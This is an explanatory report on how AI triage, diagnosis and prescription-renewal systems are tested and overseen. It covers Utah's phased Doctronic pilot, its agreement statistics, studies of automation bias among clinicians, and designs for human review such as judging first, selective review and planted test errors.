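Most tests of language models in triage and diagnosis still use simulated cases. The most ambitious so far, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested MIRA, an agent that questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a mock hospital record system with over 85,000 possible actions. A second AI played each patient, using the history in the real record.

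Doctors worked through 311 of the cases given to MIRA, an AI agent, using the same tools. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and trainees, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. MIRA also identified every patient who needed admission. It ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better.

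That is strong evidence about diagnosis but weaker evidence about triage. The cases covered eight disease categories and came from people already in an emergency department, whereas most people who contact a GP have nothing urgent. The simulated patients probably gave clearer answers than frightened people do. The original records are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Simulated patients can also reveal the diagnosis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, a November 2026 paper that compares another agent with a later version of MIRA, excluded admissions whose recorded history already disclosed it.

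A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public, had a more alarming result. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 vignettes and submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The system had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

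The 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system never under-triaged. Repeating a vignette 16 times shows how consistent the advice is without testing any new emergencies.

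By changing one detail at a time, Ramaswamy and colleagues found a fault that records might never have shown. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills, and all 16 responses included a banner linking to a suicide helpline. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger, none of the responses included the banner.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test made the system pick a letter and barred it from asking questions. The paper compares forced choices with free answers to ordinary messages. It could not test ChatGPT Health, and its forced-choice tests also gave the models different background instructions, so format was not the only thing that changed. The objection is fair for a chatbot, which can hedge and ask for more details, but it is weaker for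 a booking tool, which must eventually choose a slot even if it can ask questions first.

Newer models still under-triage some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, examined their answers to questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. None of these is its developer's strongest model today, but their different results are a reason to test the exact model a product uses.

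*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that a model would not catch such errors by escalating cases whenever it rates its own confidence as low. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence each time.

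## Withdrawing human review in stages

Even good tests miss some faults, so a health service may have clinicians check every decision at first, then check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and a licensing agency to set a state rule aside for up to a year, with two possible extensions. The office's first medical agreement, with Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The agreement largely determines how soon doctors stop checking, because the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

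### What Doctronic's AI may renew

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is, despite its title, the contract that the Utah office and the company signed in October 2025. It allows the company's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, including statins, asthma inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug with legal restrictions because of the risk of misuse). The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules, but patients keep their right to sue.

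A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a US network with records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case. It must escalate if the case is complex, falls outside its guidelines or contains conflicting information. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

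Renewal decisions depend heavily on what the patient reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Surescripts does not reliably show kidney function, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug, among other things. The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or have a free telehealth appointment, because a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of Utah adults. It made this choice partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, which they will no longer do after the first phase.

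The state also corrected the drug list after launch, removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before each renewal.

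### Three phases

Under the signed agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. On Liu and Liu's scale, the software moves at the end of the first phase from A2, where a person authorises each action, to A3, where nobody does.

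Two press reports describe the phases in ways the signed agreement doesn't support. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The parties have since amended the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the AI office's approval, so Becker's version is roughly right today. The FAQ lists no change to the second phase, so Fierce Healthcare's version still appears to be wrong.

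The amendment could make the first phase much longer. The original list sorts the drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If those are the groups, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions in advance to move all nine past the first phase.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the AI office's FAQ mentions neither an extension nor a move to the second phase. As far as the published documents show, a doctor has approved every renewal so far in America's best-known example of autonomous prescribing.

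### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare, which called the sample small, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported them as percentages without giving the number of cases. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720 (72%)** |
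| First doctor agreed | 655 (91% of 720) |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| **AI declined to renew and escalated** | **280 (28%)** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 (69% of 280) |
| Doctor found it too cautious | 87 (31% of 280) |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved are the most worrying, because in the later phases they would go straight to a pharmacy. They were not necessarily mistakes. Doctors objected because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which might have supported the renewal.

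The results are hard to interpret without the number of cases. If the AI had recommended 72 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 96%. With 720 renewals, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

Counting approval by either doctor raises the agreement rate to 97%, but this method is biased in the software's favor. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also looked at the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

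Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. The AI office has started an independent review. About three months after launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents from the company or the public, and that the company rated the disagreements as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system could exploit, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

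The AI office welcomed the software's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so may help patients, but the evidence from the first five months would then come from a more cautious version than the one in use.

### What 250 cases can show

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 cases. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1.2% (3 ÷ 250), with 95% confidence. If they find none in the first 1,250 cases, the limit falls to 0.24%. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make about 240 serious errors annually.

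These limits apply to all the drugs together and are little help in judging any one of them. Spread evenly over about 190 drugs, 250 cases is just over one per drug, and 1,250 is between six and seven. If a drug has had six renewals and no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%. Real requests won't be spread evenly, so doctors may see dozens of renewals for a common statin and none for a rarely used heart drug.

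The amended rule helps most with small drug classes. The original list has five drugs in its blood-thinner class, so 250 prescriptions would give about 50 for each and a limit of about 6% per drug. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would still give only about six for each.

All these figures hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of 2.4%.

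### Agreeing with a doctor is not the same as being right

A doctor who reviews a renewal sees the information the software gathered, so both can make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital stopped a woman's blood pressure drug last week because it was harming her kidneys, but the dispensing record still shows an active prescription. She asks for a renewal and doesn't mention the hospital. The software recommends renewal, the doctor reads the same answers and approves, and the case counts as agreement.

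High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests deserve approval. A program that approved every renewal would score well, and so would one that cleared every skin lesion.

The rate of agreement also depends on what counts as agreement. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions.

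The best argument for using agreement rates is that doctors also disagree with each other. If the software disagrees with a doctor no more often than a second doctor would, replacing the doctor may change little. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To show this, two doctors would need to judge the same cases independently, including those where the first doctor approved the renewal.

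In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish how often doctors disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of how often doctors disagree with each other. The minimum disclosures do not include the number of cases, so readers may still be unable to judge how reliable the rates are.

### Utah's other prescribing pilots

The Doctronic agreement lists the measures that the company must report but sets no pass marks for them. Later agreements with Legion Health and Nolla do set pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the pass marks it must meet. Nolla's AI writes new prescriptions for acne, and HealthDay reported the stages in its agreement.

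| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure set |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

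Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the first test in both of the other pilots, while its 97% rate would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. A threshold therefore means little unless the pilot's terms also specify how to count a case on which two doctors disagree.

Nolla's app scores the severity of acne from photographs of the face from five angles. Choosing a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one, but a mistake with an acne cream usually does much less harm than one with a blood thinner, so a smaller trial is reasonable. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, so the company has less control over the evidence than Doctronic had.

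To advance, Nolla's software must also catch every "hard stop", a reason to block a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. This requirement is good because it covers the most dangerous mistakes, but 100 patients may barely test it. If only 10 of them have a hard stop and the software catches all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients. The AI office's FAQ mentions "hundreds of cases" before promotion, which would be better, but the number of patients with a hard stop matters more than the total.

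August AI's pilot, which the state announced alongside Nolla's in October 2026, resembles Doctronic's. Its software renews existing prescriptions for stable adults, checks Surescripts, and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. At first, prescribers review renewals before they are issued, and in later phases they review them afterwards. The company needs regulators' written approval before it reduces prescribers' involvement.

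### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose still suits the patient. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

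State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it was operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They offered to share the pilot's data with the board and consult it on future proposals.

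The reply defends the first phase well, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. The board describes how renewals ought to be done. In its memorandum, the AI office notes that covering doctors often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's pilot covers.

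Other organisations objected. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals are not low-risk paperwork. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks.

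Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, defends the idea of a trial more than its design. Mello thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than dismissal because many patients cannot easily reach or afford a prescriber, doctors often do renewals unpaid, and many long-term prescriptions change little. Mello also warns, as TechTarget reported, that once people have accepted a system, its maker may change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

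The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group that discusses proposals and safeguards. In its presentation, the state asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. In October the state also signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

The two sides may disagree less than their letters suggest. The American College of Physicians would accept autonomous renewals with good enough evidence and physician oversight, and the state says it will advance a pilot only if the evidence supports doing so. They still need to agree on how much evidence is enough and who should collect it.

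### A sound rule for promotion and demotion

A rule for reducing human review should start with the highest rate of serious errors that the health service will accept, because that rate determines how many cases reviewers must check first. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If reviewers find one serious error, the requirement rises to about 4,700. A service could accept a higher limit for acne creams than for blood thinners. It should apply each limit to a group of drugs that can cause similar harm, and keep full review for drugs that patients rarely request.

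Doctors who don't work for the company should judge the cases. For at least a sample of cases, they should have the patient's full health record and give their own answer before seeing the software's. Someone should also follow up the patients, since a harmful 90-day renewal may look fine on the day a doctor reviews it. If 250 patients sign up in a month, the software could move to the next stage before any of them has finished the 90 days. To test hard stops, the company can add several hundred simulated patients who should not get the drug.

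The rule should also limit how many times a company can retry the test. Software with a true agreement rate of 92% has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% on any 100 cases. If the company can retry with new patients, it has a better than even chance of passing within four attempts. Any change to the software that could affect its decisions should restart the count, including a change that makes it less cautious. The regulator should make the final decision and publish the number of cases and errors behind it.

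Returning software to closer human review needs its own rules, because a company with thousands of customers will have strong reasons to argue that a bad month was bad luck. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, a physiotherapy pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and every case goes back to human review. The Doctronic agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time but sets no trigger for returning to full review. Full review should also resume automatically if the software's agreement with human reviewers falls below the threshold for reducing review, if monthly sampling shows that performance has worsened, or if the software loses access to prescription records.

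The company must also have enough doctors to make demotion possible, since reviewing every renewal takes 20 times as much work as reviewing 5% of them. Otherwise it would be unable to go back, like the hypothetical GP practices with one triage nurse left, and some patients could run out of medicine while it hired more doctors.

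## Designing human review that catches errors

Putting software back under full review protects patients only if the reviewers notice its mistakes. Experiments suggest they often don't, though some ways of organising the review help.

### Why reviewers miss machine errors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, explains that the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

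| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Real products err much less often than this invented one did, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown.

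A missing warning can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. The result still matters for triage, because under-triage usually takes the form of a missing warning. When a nurse receives the 61-year-old woman's form marked "routine", the screen shows nothing that would prompt the nurse to slow down.

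Language models have the same effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

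Every physician in that trial had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently didn't make them immune to the AI's mistakes, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Physicians also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Physicians who are expert in a narrow task may resist wrong advice better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and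 in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

Clinical work adds difficulties that these experiments mostly lack. Errors are rare in practice. If software errs in 1% of cases, a nurse who reviews 50 forms a day sees one mistake every two days on average, and may never find out that it was a mistake. Readers who saw a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case had more reason to be suspicious than that nurse does. Reviewers also get tired and are interrupted, and a long queue pushes them to agree because agreeing is fastest.

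The hardest problem to fix is that the reviewer often has no independent view of the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. A nurse who has only the woman's form can check whether the software read it correctly, but if the woman forgot to mention her breathlessness, the nurse would have to phone her to find out.

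### Whether teams beat their members

A clinic considering buying software wants to know whether its clinicians do better with it than without it. If the clinic is considering letting the software act alone, it needs to compare the software's performance with and without a human reviewer. In studies, human–AI teams compare much more favourably with clinicians alone than with software alone.

An analysis of 52 studies, cited in the Hindustan Times article on AI and doctors, found that clinicians who used AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Wilson and colleagues cite in *Humanwashing*, had reached a similar conclusion across many fields besides medicine. It reviewed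 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Teams did worse than their better member in tasks where people had to make a decision, as they do in triage, and gained in tasks where people had to create something.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same research and argues for a less pessimistic conclusion. It attributes the poor results to experimental designs that gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The objection is reasonable, since a nurse who uses one tool for a year may learn its weak points. But the nurse will learn them only if someone reports what happened to the patients, and most triage systems don't provide this feedback.

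Newer evidence on language models is consistent with the older studies. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though it describes the evidence as preliminary. There is less research on triage than on diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) reviewed 140 studies and found that most were about interpreting diagnostic tests.

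*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in ordinary practice, a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, between April and July 2025. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. Half had AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o and checked their notes as they typed.

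Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. Consultations took about 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured AI, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A modest benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least within two weeks and in clinics that already audited their staff's work.

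One reason may be that the officers often disregarded good advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. In at least 521 of those, the officer had not fully followed the advice, which automation bias can't explain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study at the same group of clinics, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but only after managers had actively encouraged staff to use it.

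Alerts also did little to help ambulance dispatchers. In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) used software to flag emergency calls as possible cardiac arrests and showed dispatchers an alert for a random half of the flagged calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that chance could explain. Only about one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers may reasonably trust their own judgment over an alert.

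Reviewers can follow an algorithm's bad advice and ignore its good advice. Telling them to be more sceptical would make them follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice. It is more helpful to give them a way to tell good advice from bad.

### Letting the clinician judge first

The simplest change is to hide the software's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. The nurse reads the woman's form, enters "today", and only then sees that the software's answer was "routine". Because the answers differ, the nurse knows to look at the case again. This works because people and software tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives the same explanation for why groups containing several people and several AI systems did best on written cases.

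In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering, and the other answered first. In both groups, the model then summarised where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
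| Physicians who answered first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |

Both arrangements beat conventional resources, which is encouraging because simply having access to GPT-4 had made almost no difference in an earlier trial with the same cases (76% with it and 74% without). Physicians who answered first were compared with their own first answers, so part of their gain could have come from a second look at the case.

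The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Being influenced by software this accurate is usually an advantage. The trial planted no errors, so it doesn't show which order is better for a reviewer, whose job is to catch them.

It did reveal a fault that a hospital could easily build into its own system. When the physician answered first, the model received that answer along with the case, and its own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. Agreement that arises this way is very weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. The software and the clinician should each record a rating before receiving the other's.

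AI Consult also let clinicians go first by commenting on notes they had already written. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credited the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But because the tool works from notes, it can't correct an observation that nobody wrote down.

Judging first saves no work, because the nurse has to triage every patient as if there were no software. A practice could reserve the method for dangerous complaints and a random sample of the rest. Regularly triaging unaided may also protect nurses against deskilling, but Sánchez found only one study that measured deskilling directly, and other changes over the same months might explain some of the fall in unaided detection in that study.

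### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

Reviewing only the cases the software is unsure about saves time and may also raise the catch rate. Suppose 1,000 decisions contain 10 errors, and 6 of these are among the 100 decisions the software is least certain about. Reviewers who check only those 100 would see about one error in every 17 cases instead of one in every 100. If they also had 20 minutes for each case, they might catch many more of the errors they see.

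| | Review all 1,000 | Review the 100 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reviewed cases | 10 | 6 |
| Assumed catch rate | 30% | 70% |
| Errors corrected, on average | 3 | 4.2 |
| Errors that no reviewer sees | 0 | 4 |
| Time per case | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 67 hours | 33 hours |

Selective review corrects more errors in half the time. This result depends on both assumptions, and the weaker one is that the software's uncertainty predicts its errors. Selective review corrects as many errors as full review only if the doubtful cases contain at least 4.3 of the 10 errors. If they contained only one, as they would if the software's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, reviewers would correct 0.7.

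The design misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. A classifier trained on thousands of strained backs and few heart attacks that feel like a strained back may rate the woman as routine with near certainty, and her form would never reach a nurse. The chatbots that under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in the test of 15 models reported high confidence every time. A practice therefore shouldn't rely only on the software's confidence to decide which forms a person reviews. It can also send a nurse every form that mentions certain symptoms or comes from a patient group on which the software has had little testing.

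It should also have nurses review a random sample of the confident cases, mixed in with the doubtful ones so that nobody can tell them apart. In the example, a sample of 100 from each 900 confident decisions would include less than half an error on average. Over 20,000 decisions, the samples would include about nine errors. At a 70% catch rate, the nurses would find about six, which might be enough to reveal that several involved back pain.

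Other models can supply a second estimate of uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, particularly if all the models learned from similar text.

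People can also choose which cases to hand over. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had participants play a physician who allocates scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. When the software only advised them, or when they assigned it some of the patients, they felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the ethical guidelines more closely than when it triaged everyone according to instructions they had given beforehand. However, they reported the lowest moral burden when the software triaged everyone. The study measured control, not patient outcomes, so it supports letting clinicians choose cases only if they have time to choose well.

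### Two readers for the riskiest scans

The strongest evidence for directing human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women either to this standard or to a system in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. They could also see the areas the AI marked as suspicious.

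Sánchez reviews all three published analyses of the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, so about 12 scans in every 100 had a second reader, yet the radiologists found more cancers without more false alarms. The last row of the table, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, is the most important for safety. Cancers that appear between screenings include those the readers missed, so the trial had a measure of missed cases, which evaluations of GP triage have lacked. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that fewer readings caused many more cancers to be missed.

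The trial doesn't support removing people, because a radiologist read every scan, including those the AI rated safest. The AI allocated readers by the risk of cancer rather than by its own uncertainty, which puts the second reader where a miss would do the most harm. Because the radiologists saw the AI's marks, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the allocation. The trial tested one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

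A GP practice could apply the same principle by having one nurse check every form and a second clinician check the riskiest tenth. This would cost far more than a booking tool that acts alone on 91% of requests, but it would build on an arrangement that has worked in a large trial.

### Planting known errors to measure the catch rate

A hospital can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate from their overrides, because it doesn't know how many errors they let pass. It can measure this rate by planting errors itself. Airport security does this by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. In triage, a safety officer would add invented patients with wrong ratings to the queue, ideally based on errors the software has made before. The system must hold back any booking for these patients and tell the reviewer afterwards which ones were tests.

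The experiments on automation bias measured catch rates this way, but they planted errors far too densely for a hospital to copy. Frequent errors keep reviewers alert, so a hospital that plants many will measure a higher catch rate than it normally has. Planting fewer reduces this problem, but it takes longer to collect enough results for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. In the earlier example, review did more good than harm only above a catch rate of 20%, so this result would not quite show that review helps. If reviewers catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%.

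Planting 200 errors at a rate of one per 100 forms would take 20,000 forms. A single practice would need months or years to process that many, but a group of practices could pool its results. Reviewers may also resent being tested, and will learn to recognise the planted errors if they all sound alike. A manager who uses the results to punish individual nurses will teach them to override everything that looks slightly odd, which raises the number of correct ratings they overturn. The hospital should therefore count overturned correct ratings as well.

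### Limiting the caseload

The argument for capping the number of cases per reviewer rests on general knowledge about attention. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads, and that people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once. These findings are not enough to set the cap at a specific number. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who carefully examined complex cases with AI took more than ten minutes on each. Most requests to a GP are simpler, but 20 seconds is too little for any of them. An insurance doctor who signs refusals in batches also spends too little time on each.

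A practice could set its own cap on review speed by comparing the share of planted errors that nurses catch at different speeds. If nurses catch 40% at 15 forms an hour and 15% at 30, they correct more errors per hour at the slower speed, even though they review half as many forms. If one form in 100 contains an error, a nurse corrects 0.06 errors an hour at the slower speed and 0.045 at the faster one.

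A cap requires more staff. At 15 forms an hour per nurse, the group of practices that received 600 forms a day would again need all five of its nurses. The practice also has to decide in advance what happens to forms above the cap. In the earlier example, the manager set bookings to confirm themselves after 30 minutes, so during every backlog the algorithm's decisions took effect without review. It would be safer to tell patients that the form is closed for the day and how to get urgent help, or to call in another clinician.

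### Approving a plan that the AI has prepared

In another arrangement, the AI questions the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, and a doctor later approves or changes the draft. Google tested this in 2025 with a version of AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations, that could not give individual medical advice. The AI took histories by text chat from actors playing patients and wrote up each case for a primary care doctor, who could edit the note, the plan and the message to the patient before anything was sent.

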